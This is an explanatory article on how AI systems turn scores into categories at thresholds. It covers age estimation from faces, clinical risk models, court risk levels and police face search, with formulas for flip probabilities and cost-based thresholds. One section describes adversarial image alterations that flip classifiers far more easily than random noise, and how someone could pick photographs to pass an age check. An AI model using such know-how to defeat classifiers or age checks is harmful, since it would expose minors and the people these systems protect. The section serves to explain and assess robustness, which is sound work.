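# Calibration and warnings for AI outputs that change category at a threshold

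## How a continuous score becomes a category

Many AI systems compute a number, the *score*, and report a label, the *category*. The *threshold* is the score at which the category changes. Age-checking software estimates an age from a photograph of a face and reports "over 18" or "under 18". Face recognition software measures how similar two pictures are and reports "match" or "no match". A hospital's prediction model computes a patient's probability of having a disease and reports "high risk" or "low risk".

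To convert a score into a category, a program simply compares the score with a threshold and reports one category if the score reaches it and the other if it does not. This causes problems because a tiny change in the score can change the category if it crosses the threshold, while a much larger change that stays on one side has no effect. That tiny change can then decide whether a sale goes through or whether a surgeon operates or waits.

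### One photograph, two answers

An adults-only website can use software to estimate a visitor's age from a photograph. The software finds the face, extracts features from it and converts them into an age. *Facial Age Estimation* (Guest, Lievens and colleagues, 2025) describes how early systems relied on hand-picked features such as wrinkle density and skin texture, while newer ones are neural networks that learn the useful features from example images. Suppose the software estimates a visitor's age as 17.9. The website admits only visitors estimated to be over 18, so it refuses her. If she had sat nearer the window, the estimate might have been 18.1 and she would have been admitted, even though the two estimates differ by only about ten weeks.

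Very likely nobody at the website sees either number. In *Reconceptualizing Age Assurance as a Sociotechnical Problem*, Ma, Dumaru and colleagues (2026) reviewed 85 publications on age checks for children and divided each check into the evidence a person supplies, the component that evaluates it, the resulting claim about age, and the decision based on that claim. Often a visitor supplies the evidence, a verification company evaluates it, and the website receives the claim and acts on it. Ma and colleagues point out that a government identity card and a birth date the visitor typed in can lead to the same claim. The website may therefore not know what evidence the claim rests on or how close the case was.

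The *margin* is the distance between a score and the threshold, here a tenth of a year. A *borderline case* is one whose margin is small compared with the usual error in its score. A tenth of a year would be a comfortable margin for an instrument accurate to the day, but it is negligible when estimating age from faces. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (Athar, Koner and colleagues, 2026) tested photographs from India's national identity system and found an average error of about two years at the 18 threshold, measured against the ages people had declared.

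A *false positive* is a case wrongly placed above the threshold, such as a 17-year-old visitor whose age is estimated at 18.1 when the threshold is 18. A *false negative* is a case wrongly placed below it, such as a 19-year-old estimated at 17.9. ("Positive" here means only "above the threshold".) How often these errors occur depends as much on the visitors' ages as on the software. An estimate that is five years off still puts a 40-year-old above the threshold, but one-year errors can misclassify many people aged 17 and 18. Guest and colleagues therefore separate tests that compare estimated with actual ages from tests that check the answers to the question "Is this person over 18?"

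A perfect estimate of the visitor's age would eliminate both kinds of error, because the true age is on the same scale as the score. But a patient either has the disease or doesn't, so even an exactly right probability leaves some healthy patients above the threshold and some sick ones below it. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) therefore treats both errors as unavoidable.

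### Why organisations report categories at all

The simplest reason to turn a score into a category is that somebody has to act on it. An airline with a storm forecast must either cancel the flight or let it leave. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, give the example of a doctor who rarely needs to tell a 73% risk from a 74% risk, but does need to know whether a patient's risk is above the 80% that might call for immediate attention. Wynants and colleagues otherwise criticize risk groups but accept them in emergency medicine, where staff must sort patients quickly.

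Another reason is uniformity. A minimum age of 18 applies to everyone, and if each shop assistant could weigh an estimate of 17.9 on its merits, the rule would differ from shop to shop. Uniformity also matters in courts. Judges in the United States often receive the output of risk assessment tools, which estimate how likely a defendant is to offend again and usually report a level such as "medium". Greene, Shmueli and colleagues (2020), in *Forks Over Knives*, accept that such levels can make judges more consistent, because different judges may read the same raw probability differently. They cite a study in which judges in the Eastern District of New York disagreed about the probabilities that "beyond a reasonable doubt" and other standards of proof stand for. But that study also gives a reason to doubt that levels help, since judges may disagree in the same way about what "medium risk" means.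 Greene and colleagues report little evidence that risk levels lead to better-informed decisions.

However, turning a score into a category loses information. Wynants and colleagues observe that everyone within a category is assumed to have the same risk, while two people with nearly equal risks on either side of the threshold may get different treatment. Their example is a model that predicts whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Of 100 women with a predicted risk of 30%, about 30 have cancer. All 100 would be "low risk" under a threshold of 31%, which minimises the number of wrong classifications in the study data, but "high risk" under a threshold of 6%, which Wynants and colleagues derive from the harm that each kind of error does.

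A category label also doesn't show where the category begins and ends. Greene and colleagues note that "high risk" in a court report might cover every probability from 50% to 99%. They describe an Iowa case, *State v. Gordon*, in which a man was rated high risk for sexual re-offending on a tool with three categories and average risk on a tool with five. A judge who sees only the two labels cannot tell whether the tools produced different estimates of his risk or only had different category boundaries.

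The need to act justifies a threshold, but it does not justify discarding the score after the threshold has been applied. Wynants and colleagues suggest that doctors can tell a patient her own risk and compare it with the recommended threshold, which keeps the rule and gives her something to discuss. Sharing the score is harder to reconcile with the argument for uniformity. A judge who sees that a defendant only just reached "high risk" may treat him more leniently than the label suggests, using the discretion that a uniform rule was supposed to remove.

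### Calibration

A threshold on a probability makes sense only if the probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that they match observed frequencies. Of all the cases given a forecast of 80%, for example, about 80% should turn out positive. No single case can confirm or refute a forecast of 80%, so checking calibration requires many cases. The table gives invented results for 350 patients.

| Stated probability of disease | Patients | Number expected to have it | Number who had it | Observed frequency |
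|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 20 | 20 | 10% |
| 30% | 100 | 30 | 45 | 45% |
| 80% | 50 | 40 | 40 | 80% |

The invented model is well calibrated at 10% and at 80%, but 45% of the patients it scores at 30% have the disease. Whether this error affects referrals depends on the threshold. If a clinic refers everyone at 20% or more, it still refers these patients, because 30% and 45% are both above 20%. If it refers only at 40% or more, it sends home 100 patients whose actual rate of disease is above its threshold. Published measures of calibration differ in how well they detect errors like this one.

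A well-calibrated forecast can also be useless. Rossellini and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns a probability of 75% to every case in a population where 75% of cases are positive. The model is perfectly calibrated but cannot separate one case from another. The ability to rank positive cases above negative ones is called *discrimination*, and a model can have either calibration or discrimination without the other.

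An estimated age is not a probability, so calibration in this sense does not apply until someone converts the estimate into one. If errors follow a bell curve centred on the estimate and average two years in size, an estimate of 17.9 means a probability of a little over 48% that the visitor is over 18. An estimate of 18.1 means a little under 52%, so a difference of about three percentage points changes the answer from no to yes.

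### Three meanings of "confidence"

Many systems report a number called "confidence" along with the category. People use the word for at least three quantities, and one can be high while another is low.

If a well-calibrated model gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and reports "disease", the probability that this category is correct is 80%.

Another is the uncertainty in that probability. Pearl (2013), in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, compares an ordinary coin with one that a crooked gambler minted. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the gambler's coin is fair, a 10% chance that it lands heads 60% of the time and a 10% chance that it lands heads 40% of the time. The probability of heads on the next toss is 50% for both coins, so a bettor should bet the same way on either. Yet most people would be surer of the 50% for the ordinary coin,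 because nothing they are likely to learn about it would change the figure.

Medical statisticians express this kind of uncertainty as an interval. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, give the example of a hypothetical 54-year-old with a brain injury. A published model puts this patient's risk of death or severe disability within six months at 59%, with a 95% interval from 47.7% to 69.3%. The width reflects the limited data used to build the model, since a different sample of patients would have produced a somewhat different model and estimate. The interval does not account for input errors, such as a wrongly entered age.

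That mistake belongs to the remaining meaning, the chance that the category would stay the same if the score were recomputed from the true data. Two papers study similar questions. Chen's *Robust Decision Making with the Same-Decision Probability* uses the probability that a decision-maker would decide the same way after learning what she does not yet know, which concerns missing facts rather than wrong ones. *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2026) compares how uncertain a prediction is with how much uncertainty it could tolerate without changing. It alters the model and leaves the input alone, so its results apply here only by analogy. On its benchmark datasets, a combination of the two kinds of measure could identify unreliable predictions better than either kind alone, which suggests that they measure different things.

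A patient's risk category can be practically certain even when her diagnosis is not. In an invented example, a patient's true probability of having a disease is 52%, and the clinic classes her as "high risk" because it refers everyone at 20% or more. Staff have measured her carefully, and any plausible remaining error would put the score between 49% and 55%. Correcting the measurements is practically certain to leave her category unchanged, because the score would have to fall by more than 32 percentage points to change it. But as a prediction that she has the disease, the category is barely better than a coin toss. A doctor who reads "confidence: 52%" on the screen may well order the measurements again. This would waste time, because about half the patients exactly like her have the disease, and measuring her again will not alter that.

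For the website visitor with an estimated age of 18.1, the probability of being over 18 is also about 52%. A second photograph is worth taking here. If better pictures shift the estimate up or down with a standard deviation of half a year, for example, the "yes" changes to a "no" about two times in five.

A category can be fragile even when the score is high. Suppose a face recognition system reports a match at 95% or more, and a pair of pictures scores 96%. If the system is well calibrated, the match is very probably correct, but slightly blurring one picture would remove the match if it lowered the score by two percentage points. A wide interval, on the other hand, does not always make a category fragile. *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size*, a paper on how much data prediction models need, points out that an interval from 30% to 95% may not matter if every value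 in it counts as high risk, as it would with the 10% threshold the paper mentions for heart disease. Close to a threshold, much smaller uncertainties can change the category. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would choose a biopsy for prostate cancer at a risk of 5% or more. The model's equation puts his risk at 5.1%, but averaging over the uncertainty in the model gives 4.7%, which reverses the advice even though his data are unchanged.

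A category is not safe just because no further information is coming. A website that accepts only one photograph, for example, does not make that photograph more reliable. Pearl discusses a patient whose chance of stomach cancer is 10%, simply because that is the usual rate at the specialist's clinic. The specialist is unwilling to decide before asking more questions. Afterwards the chance may still be 10%, but an endoscopy may now be reasonable because more questions would hardly change that estimate. Pearl then imagines a patient who refuses to answer any questions. His estimate will not change either, but nobody is any surer of it.

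## How a small input error changes the category

An *input error* is a difference between the data a system receives and the true data, such as blur in a photograph, an inaccurate blood pressure reading from a badly fitted cuff or two swapped digits in a birth date. A *flip* is a change of category caused by an input error or anything else that should not affect the category.

### The chance that one case flips

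Let *s* be the true score, meaning the score without any error, and *t* the threshold. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ, so that about two thirds of them are smaller than σ and about 95% are smaller than 2σ. A true score above the threshold flips if the error is negative and larger than the distance to the threshold. A true score below it flips if the error is positive and larger than that distance. Because the curve is symmetric, the same formula covers both cases:

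chance of a flip = Φ(−|*s* − *t*| / σ)

Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve below the point *z* standard deviations above its centre. In age estimation, *s* is the visitor's actual age, *t* is 18, and 2.5 years is a realistic σ. The average size of an error on a bell curve is about 0.8σ, so a σ of 2.5 years means an average error of two years, which is what Athar and colleagues found for Indian identity photographs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) continually tests age-estimation software. In its October 2024 results, the lowest average error for ages 13 to 16 was 1.88 years, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*. Biometric Update's *Age estimation leaders emerge in NIST evaluation* gives an average error of about 2.75 years for the leading software across a wider range of ages, which would mean a σ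 of about 3.4 years.

| Distance of actual age from 18 | Distance divided by σ | Chance of a flip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50% |
| 6 months | 0.2 | 42% |
| 1 year | 0.4 | 34% |
| 2.5 years | 1 | 16% |
| 5 years | 2 | 2% |

A visitor aged 17 and a half therefore passes as an adult about 42% of the time, and a 13-year-old about 2% of the time. Better software that halves σ to 1.25 years nearly eliminates the 13-year-old's chance of passing, but the 17-and-a-half-year-old still passes 34% of the time.

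A σ of 2.5 years covers all the error in the age estimate, whether it comes from the photograph or the software. When NIST photographed a staff member with different expressions, with and without glasses, the estimates of all six algorithms it tested varied. To find the chance that a different photograph would change the category, let *s* be the estimate averaged over many photographs and σ the spread from one photograph to the next. If σ is half a year and *s* is half a year from the threshold, 16% of photographs will give an estimate on the other side of the threshold from *s*.

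In a system with three or more categories, an error can move a score out of a middle category in either direction. *Classification testing* (2026), which deals with sorting statistical estimates into categories such as "negligible" and "substantial", adds the probabilities of these two errors. The total is largest when the true value lies at the edge of the middle category. When scores are simply compared with two thresholds, the paper's formula implies that narrow middle categories are very unreliable. If "medium risk" is only one σ wide, a patient whose true score is at its centre gets a different label 62% of the time, and a patient at its edge 66% of the time.

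One guarantee holds even when errors do not follow a bell curve. An image classifier with many categories computes a score for each one and reports the category with the highest score, so its margin is the winner's lead over the runner-up. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves that the winner can change only if the change in its own score and the largest change in any other score add up to at least that lead. With one score and one threshold, an error of at most two years cannot flip a case that is more than two years from the threshold. A larger error does not always flip the case, because it can move the score further from the threshold.

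### Working back from the observed score

In practice a website has the estimate, not the actual age. Using an estimate of 18.5 as *s*, which gives a 42% chance that the visitor is under 18, is correct only if all ages around 18 were about equally likely before anyone took the photograph.

JCGM (2012), a guide from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology on deciding whether products meet a specification, uses Bayes' theorem for the general case. The theorem multiplies the probability of each possible true value before the measurement by the probability that the instrument would show the observed value if that were the true one, then rescales the products to add up to one. The results are the probabilities after the measurement. When little is known beforehand, the simple formula is a good approximation. In one of the guide's examples, a drinks container must withstand a pressure of 490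 kilopascals, and a test gives 509.7 with a σ of 8.6. The result is 2.3σ above the limit, so the probability that the container met the requirement is 99%.

The probability that the visitor with an estimate of 18.5 is under 18 can depend more on the ages of the other visitors than on the photograph. Suppose visitors to a wine merchant's website have an average age of 30, with a standard deviation of eight years. The probability is then 26%. If the same software gives the same estimate at a school open day, where the average age is 16 with a standard deviation of a year and a half, the probability is 85%. It is higher because the school has many 16-year-olds whose age the software could overestimate and hardly any 20-year-olds whose age it could underestimate. A company that sells age estimation therefore cannot give all its customers the same error probability for an estimate of 18.5.

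### From errors in the data to an error in the score

So far σ has described the error in the score, but errors enter through the inputs. To convert one into the other, work out how much the score changes when each input changes slightly. These rates of change form a list called the *gradient*, *g*. The sizes of the input errors, and their tendency to occur together, form a table called the *covariance matrix*, *C*. For small errors,

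σ² ≈ *g*ᵀ *C* *g*

With two inputs whose errors are unrelated, the formula reduces to multiplying each input's error by the score's rate of change with that input, squaring the results and adding them. In an invented model of heart disease risk, the score rises by 0.2 percentage points for each unit of blood pressure and by 2 points for each unit of cholesterol. If the input errors have standard deviations of 3.5 and 0.3 units, blood pressure contributes 0.7 points and cholesterol 0.6. Then σ² is 0.49 + 0.36 = 0.85, and σ is about 0.92 points. A patient whose true score is one point above the threshold has a 14% chance of a flip.

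If the two errors tend to go in the same direction, treating them as unrelated understates the risk. With a correlation of 0.5, σ rises to 1.13 points and the patient's chance of a flip rises to 19%.

A mistyped date can change the score far more than any likely error in blood pressure or cholesterol. Suppose the same model adds 0.8 points for each year of age, and a clerk enters 1985 instead of 1958 as a patient's year of birth. The patient's recorded age drops by 27 years and the score falls by about 22 points. If this happens in one record in a thousand, it adds about 0.47 to σ², almost as much as the blood pressure errors in all the records. But the resulting σ of 1.15 points overstates the error for 999 of the thousand patients and badly understates it for the one with the wrong date. Rare, large errors therefore need a separate check, which is to run the model again with a wrong date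 and see whether the category changes.

Fields that hold only "yes" or "no" have no gradual rate of change, so they need a different calculation. In *Don't Fear the Bit Flips*, Sala, Kabir and colleagues compute the probability that a category stays the same when each field has a given chance of being wrong. One of their examples has two fields, each wrong 10% of the time. The first is only slightly more informative than the second, but it alone determines the category because it prevails whenever the two disagree. The category stays the same 90% of the time. Using all the available error correction on the first field raises this to 99.1%, while using it all on the second has no effect. In another example, the classifier assigns one of its categories only when both fields have the required value, and dividing the protection equally works best. The best way to divide protection between fields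 therefore depends on how the model combines them.

Some typing errors leave no way to tell what the typist meant. *A categorical error sensitivity index (ISEC)* (2026) describes entries that are equally close to two valid values, or closer to the wrong one. The diagnosis codes for type 1 and type 2 diabetes, for example, are E10 and E11. If a clerk types "E1", the entry is one keystroke away from both codes, so software that compares only the spelling cannot choose between them.

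The gradient formula can also fail when errors interact. *Tangent incompleteness under coupled image transformations* (2026) applied 64 combinations of rotation and shift to each of 256 images and tried to predict when an image classifier's answer would change. Accounting for the interaction between rotation and shift produced 325 fewer false alarms than treating them separately, but missed 40 more real changes. The simplest remedy is to skip the approximation and instead draw many plausible errors at random, run the model on each altered input and count how often the category changes.

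### How many cases flip

The number of flips in a whole population depends on how many cases lie near the threshold. Let *f*(*t*) be the density of cases there, for example the share of visitors per year of age around 18. If the software overestimates everyone by one year, it flips the visitors aged 17 to 18. If it underestimates everyone by one year, it flips those aged 18 to 19. Either way the share is *f*(*t*) multiplied by one year, and a three-year error flips about three times as many. The share of cases that flip is therefore the density at the threshold multiplied by the average size of the error, whatever its direction. For a bell curve that average is σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ, which gives

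share of cases that flip ≈ *f*(*t*) · σ · √(2/π)

Adding up Φ(−|*s* − *t*| / σ) over all the true scores gives the same result. The approximation works well if the density is fairly constant, or changes at a steady rate, within about 2σ of the threshold.

Suppose each year of age around 18 accounts for 6% of a games platform's users but only 1% of a wine merchant's visitors. With a σ of 2.5 years, the software puts about 12% of the platform's users and about 2% of the merchant's visitors in the wrong category. The error per photograph is the same, but a larger share of the platform's users are close to the threshold. JCGM similarly notes that a factory process that rarely makes items near a limit leaves less opportunity for wrong decisions.

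At the games platform, about half the flips go up and half go down, so the share of users classed as adults hardly changes. A manager who compares only this share with the true share of adults would conclude that the software works well, although one user in eight is in the wrong category.

An organisation can estimate *f*(*t*) from its own records. *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical AI before hospitals use it, measures the share of patients whose scores lie within a chosen distance of the threshold. Dividing this share by twice the distance gives the density. If 8% of patients score within two points of the threshold, the density is 2% per point, and the invented heart disease model, with its σ of 0.92 points, would change the category of about 1.5% of patients. Moving the threshold to a point where fewer patients score nearby would reduce that percentage, but the best position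 also depends on the consequences of each kind of error.

### Errors that move every score the same way

Unlike random errors, which go in both directions, a *systematic error* moves every score in the same direction, as when poor lighting makes everyone look a year older. If *b* is the size of the shift, it flips a share of cases equal to about *f*(*t*) · |*b*|. On the games platform, a one-year overestimate with no other error would flip about 6% of users, all minors whom the software now classes as adults. That is half as many flips as the random errors cause, but it raises the share of users classed as adults by the full six percentage points.

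Adding a one-year overestimate to a random error with a σ of 2.5 years raises the 17-and-a-half-year-old's chance of passing as an adult from 42% to 58%, and the 13-year-old's from about 2% to about 5%. Taking more photographs in the same light reduces the random error but not the overestimate.

Raising every score by one point has the same effect on the categories as lowering the threshold by one point. *RISED* includes a "threshold flip rate", the share of patients who change category when a hospital moves the threshold. A hospital can use the same calculation to find out how many patients a miscalibrated sensor would put in the wrong category.

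Blood pressure readings contain both kinds of error. According to *Routine versus standardized blood pressure measurements*, clinics often follow the recommended procedure poorly, which makes readings less reproducible and too high on average. Always using the arm with the higher reading can also only raise the result. In *Interarm blood pressure difference and risk assessment*, 32.8% of participants had a ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease above 10% when the calculation used the higher arm, and 30.4% when it used the lower arm, so the choice of arm moved 2.4% of participants across the threshold. An earlier meta-analysis put this figure at 3.5%, but estimated that 12% of people would change category when the threshold applied to blood pressure itself. Fewer people change risk category probably because blood pressure is only one of several inputs to the risk calculation, so an error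 in it has less effect on the result.

### Category changes in measured data

The largest direct test here used blood pressure readings and a threshold, with no AI. In *Within‐Visit Blood Pressure Variability and Protocol‐Dependent Hypertension Screening Classification*, Mamun, Rashid and colleagues (2026) analysed a survey of 9,275 adults in Bangladesh, each with three readings from one visit. Blood pressure counted as "raised" at 140 millimetres of mercury for the systolic (upper) figure or 90 for the diastolic (lower) one. They compared the category from the first reading with the category from the average of the other two. The systolic figure typically varied by about 3.5 millimetres within a person, and 5.58% of participants changed category.

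These changes were strongly concentrated near the threshold. The table compares the observed share of people who moved from "raised" to "not raised" with a rough calculation. The calculation assumes that people are spread evenly within each row and that the systolic differences follow a bell curve with the survey's average of 1.2 millimetres and standard deviation of about 4.7.

| First reading above the threshold by | Calculated share who moved down | Observed share |
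|---|---|---|
| Less than 5 mm | 40% | 46% |
| 5 to under 10 mm | 10% | 11% |
| 10 to under 20 mm | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| 20 mm or more | Under 0.1% | 0.4% |

The formula correctly predicts the steep decline but predicts too few changes in every row. The calculation is crude because many people exceeded only the diastolic threshold, where the differences were smaller. The effect described in the school example is a likely reason for the shortfall. Fewer people have high blood pressure than moderate blood pressure, so a first reading just above the threshold is more often too high than too low. Mamun and colleagues warn about this effect. Together with the general fall in pressure after the first reading, it also helps explain why 4.65% of all participants moved down and only 0.94% moved up.

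A few cases in a population may flip between categories often while most never do. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026) studied a rule by which manufacturers approve a production process if an index of its precision reaches 1.33. The index contained errors because it was computed from small samples. At least half of the 880 measured dimensions never flipped, but 7.84% flipped more than 20% of the time. Nearly all the instability occurred within 0.5 of the threshold.

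AI classifiers can also change their answers after very small changes to the input. *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier* (2026) tested a neural network that receives speech as a series of timed pulses. It tried 725,070 timing changes across 100 speech inputs, each a shift to a neighbouring time slot, and 3.56% of them changed the category. Only a fifth of these category changes turned a right answer into a wrong one. The rest began with a wrong answer and either corrected it or replaced it with another wrong one, so the rate of category changes alone does not measure the harm that noise does.

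The choice of test cases can raise a flip rate considerably. In *Tangent incompleteness under coupled image transformations*, the classifier changed its answer for 3,064 of the 16,384 altered images, or 18.7%. But one group of images was chosen for its small margins, so ordinary images would probably flip less often. The same caution applies to *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), which tested vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, and reports flip rates of about 50% when the images contained faint random noise. That study also found that stronger noise reduced the margins even when the answer stayed the same. Recording margins can therefore reveal a weakening that counting flips would miss.

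### Changes that somebody chooses

A person who wants a particular category can look for the input change that moves the score furthest. Such a change can switch the category even when it is much smaller than the random noise the system normally tolerates.

A digital image is a list of *n* numbers, and altering it moves it in a space with *n* dimensions. For small alterations, only the part of the movement along the score's gradient changes the score. An alteration chosen to change the score can go entirely in that direction, whereas a random one spreads over all the dimensions, and typically only about 1/√*n* of its length lies along the gradient. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, so a random alteration typically has to be about 55 times as long as a chosen one to change the score by the same amount.

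Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) measured this gap in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*. They trained networks to distinguish pairs of categories, such as aeroplanes and cats, in images of that size. For a typical pair, a small, deliberately chosen alteration could change the network's answer on about 90% of the test images. They then tried 2,000 random alterations on each of these vulnerable images. When the random alterations were up to five times as large as the smallest successful chosen one, the answer changed at least once for only about 2.6% of the images. When they were up to ten times as large, it changed for about 41%. This is more than the simple geometric argument predicts, probably because the boundaries between categories in real networks are curved. For two existing networks and much larger images, random alterations up to ten times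 as large as the smallest successful chosen one changed the answer for fewer than 3% of the vulnerable images.

Surviving random noise is therefore good evidence that accidental noise of that kind and size will rarely change the category, but a deliberately chosen alteration may still change it. Testing more random alterations hardly helps, because the number needed to find one harmful alteration can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, as Sutton and colleagues show. In their experiments, adding random noise during training lowered accuracy considerably without making the networks much less vulnerable.

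The distinction matters most when the person who supplies the input wants a particular answer. A patient usually has no reason to distort a blood pressure reading, so random and systematic errors are the main concern. A 16-year-old who wants to enter an adults-only website chooses which photograph to submit, so a σ measured on ordinary photographs may greatly understate the chance that the software lets him in.

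## What a flip costs and where to put the threshold

A clinic that refers a healthy patient wastes an appointment and worries her needlessly. If it sends home a patient who has the disease, she may go months without treatment. The best threshold and the harm done by a flip both depend on how serious these two mistakes are relative to each other.

### Deriving the threshold from the costs

Let c_FP be the cost of a false positive and c_FN the cost of a false negative, each counted as the extra harm compared with making the right choice for the same person. Take a patient who has the disease with probability *p*. Referring her is a mistake only if she is healthy, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) · c_FP. Sending her home is a mistake only if she is ill, so its expected cost is *p* · c_FN. Referral is the cheaper choice when

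(1 − *p*) · c_FP < *p* · c_FN

Solving for *p* shows that the clinic should refer her when *p* is above

t* = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

Suppose an unnecessary referral costs £200 and a missed case costs £800. The threshold is then 200 / (200 + 800), or 20%. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so doubling both leaves the threshold unchanged. The 6% threshold for ovarian tumours described earlier implies that missing a cancer does about 16 times as much harm as a false positive. A 50% threshold implies that both mistakes are equally bad, and an organisation that leaves its software at a default of 50% is acting on that judgement even if nobody there discussed it.

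| Probability of disease | Expected cost of referring | Expected cost of sending home | Extra cost of the worse choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | £190 | £40 | £150 |
| 18% | £164 | £144 | £20 |
| 20% | £160 | £160 | £0 |
| 22% | £156 | £176 | £20 |
| 50% | £100 | £400 | £300 |

The last column is the difference between the two expected costs. In general, choosing the wrong side costs

(c_FP + c_FN) · |*p* − t*|

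In the example, the two costs add up to £1,000, so each percentage point between the patient's probability and the threshold adds £10 to the average cost of a flip. At the 20% threshold, the two choices cost the same on average, so a flip there costs nothing on average.

### Why small random errors cost so little

Cases near the threshold are the most likely to flip, but a flip there also does the least harm. To see how the two effects combine, suppose the system reports *p* plus a random error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. As with the age estimates, an error of size *e* flips a share of about *f*(t*) · *e* of all cases, where *f*(t*) is the density of cases at the threshold.

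These cases are spread roughly evenly between the threshold and a distance of *e* from it. Their average distance is *e*/2, so each costs (c_FP + c_FN) · *e*/2 on average. Multiplying this by their share gives a loss proportional to *e*². Since the average of *e*² over all errors is σ²,

average loss per case ≈ (c_FP + c_FN) · *f*(t*) · σ² / 2

The table applies this to 10,000 patients at the invented clinic, assuming that 2% of them fall within each percentage point around the threshold.

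| σ of the error in the probability | Patients whose category flips | Total loss | Loss per flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 160 | £1,000 | £6 |
| 2 points | 319 | £4,000 | £13 |
| 4 points | 638 | £16,000 | £25 |

Doubling the noise doubles the number of flips but quadruples the loss they cause. That loss is small compared with the losses that would remain even if *p* were measured perfectly. A patient at exactly 20% costs the clinic £160 on average whatever it does, because nobody knows whether she is ill.

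This is the strongest argument that borderline flips matter little. Although 160 patients got the wrong referral decision, the clinic would have lost almost as much on them without any noise. The formula also limits what the clinic should pay for steadier scores. Repeating a measurement for all 10,000 patients to remove one point of noise is worth at most £1,000, or 10p a patient.

### Where the argument breaks down

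The calculation assumes that the reported probabilities are right on average, and miscalibration can cost far more than noise. Suppose the clinic's model reports probabilities ten percentage points too low for everyone near the threshold. The clinic then sends home every patient whose true probability is between 20% and 30%. At the same density, that is 2,000 of the 10,000 patients. Their true probabilities are on average five points above the threshold, so sending them home costs £50 each, or £100,000 in total. A small margin also no longer means that little is at stake. A patient with a reported probability of 20% has a true probability of 30%, so sending her home costs £100 on average instead of nothing.

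Noise alone can cause a little of this miscalibration if low probabilities are much more common than high ones, as low ages were at the school open day. The formula leaves out this effect because it assumes that cases are spread evenly around the threshold.

A flip also does more harm if the threshold does not reflect the harms of each kind of error. In the ovarian tumour example, calling a woman with a 30% risk "low risk" does as much harm, on average, as four false positives, because her risk is 24 points above the 6% threshold that reflects those harms. A threshold of 31% makes her look like a borderline case whose category hardly matters. If noise lifts her score over 31%, the flip helps her. Her doctors would gain far more by lowering the threshold than by making the scores steadier.

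A threshold that suits most people can be wrong for some. Suppose follow-up tests are dangerous for a frail patient, so that an unnecessary referral costs £800 and a missed case £1,200. Her own threshold is 40%. If her probability is 20% and noise lifts her score just over the clinic's threshold, referring her costs £400 more on average than not referring her, although by the clinic's figures the flip costs nothing. A doctor can allow for her frailty only if he sees the probability as well as the label.

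The argument does not carry over directly to age checks either, because it concerns errors in a probability, whereas a person's actual age settles whether she is over 18. If a shop faces the same fine for selling wine to a customer a month short of 18 as to a 15-year-old, each false positive incurs the full fine, however close the customer is to 18. The shop's loss from fines is then proportional to σ, like the number of flips, so halving the error only halves the loss. The argument's smaller loss applies again if the shop counts harm to the customer instead of fines, since wine is hardly more dangerous to someone a month younger.

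Averages also leave out fairness to the individual. Two patients with probabilities of 19.9% and 20.1% are practically identical, but one gets an appointment and the other goes home. The clinic can defend this because the benefits and burdens of a referral balance at 20% and fall on the same patient, so neither patient has lost anything on average. That defense fails for a defendant whose risk score is at the threshold for detention, because detention harms him to protect other people. The court may be indifferent between holding him and releasing him because the harm to him balances the danger to others, but a flip to detention still takes away his freedom.

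A defender of thresholds could answer that every threshold separates nearly identical people, even without noise. Noise softens the jump, because someone just below the threshold has almost the same chance of getting the better result as someone just above it. But this works like a fair lottery only if everyone's errors are independent and equally large. If software makes larger errors on the faces of one group, the same people keep getting the worse result.

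### The police face-search algorithm

The Police National Database holds about 19 million photographs of people whom British police have detained. Officers with a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a security camera, can search these photographs for similar faces. The software gives each comparison a similarity score. If a threshold is set, only photographs that score above it appear on the list of candidates. Police run about 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test of the software.

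The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (October 2025) describes that test. It covered Cognitec's algorithm, which runs the database's face search. The test photographs showed 401 volunteers aged 12 to 76, whom the Metropolitan Police had recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets. The laboratory searched for them in a database of about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of men and women and of Asian, Black and White people. In 3,513 searches the database contained another photograph of the volunteer. In a further 3,914 it did not, so any candidate above the threshold was a false positive. The false positive rate is the share of these 3,914 searches that returned at least one candidate.

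With no threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. It is therefore very good at finding the most similar face, but it is harder to decide whether that face belongs to the same person. At a threshold of 0.9, the software found 91.9% of true matches with no false positives. At 0.8, it found 99.0%, with a false positive rate of 2.7%. At 0.7, it found less than one percentage point more, and the false positive rate rose to 32.6%. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, gives a threshold of 0.6 for some live police cameras, but similarity scores from different algorithms are not comparable.

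| Group | True matches found at 0.9 | True matches found at 0.8 | False positive rate at 0.9 | False positive rate at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.9% | 99.0% | 0% | 2.7% |
| White | 91.3% | 98.7% | 0% | 0.04% |
| Asian | 97.9% | 99.4% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Black | 86.9% | 99.2% | 0% | 5.5% |
| White women | 92.1% | 98.6% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Black women | 90.1% | 99.4% | 0% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 83.0% | 98.9% | 0% | 0.4% |

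The false positive rate at 0.8 was about a hundred times as high for Black women as for White women. That ratio is imprecise because the standard error for White women is as large as their rate. But the gap is far too large to be chance, since the standard error for Black women is only 2.6 percentage points. The difference between Asian and Black subjects was not statistically significant.

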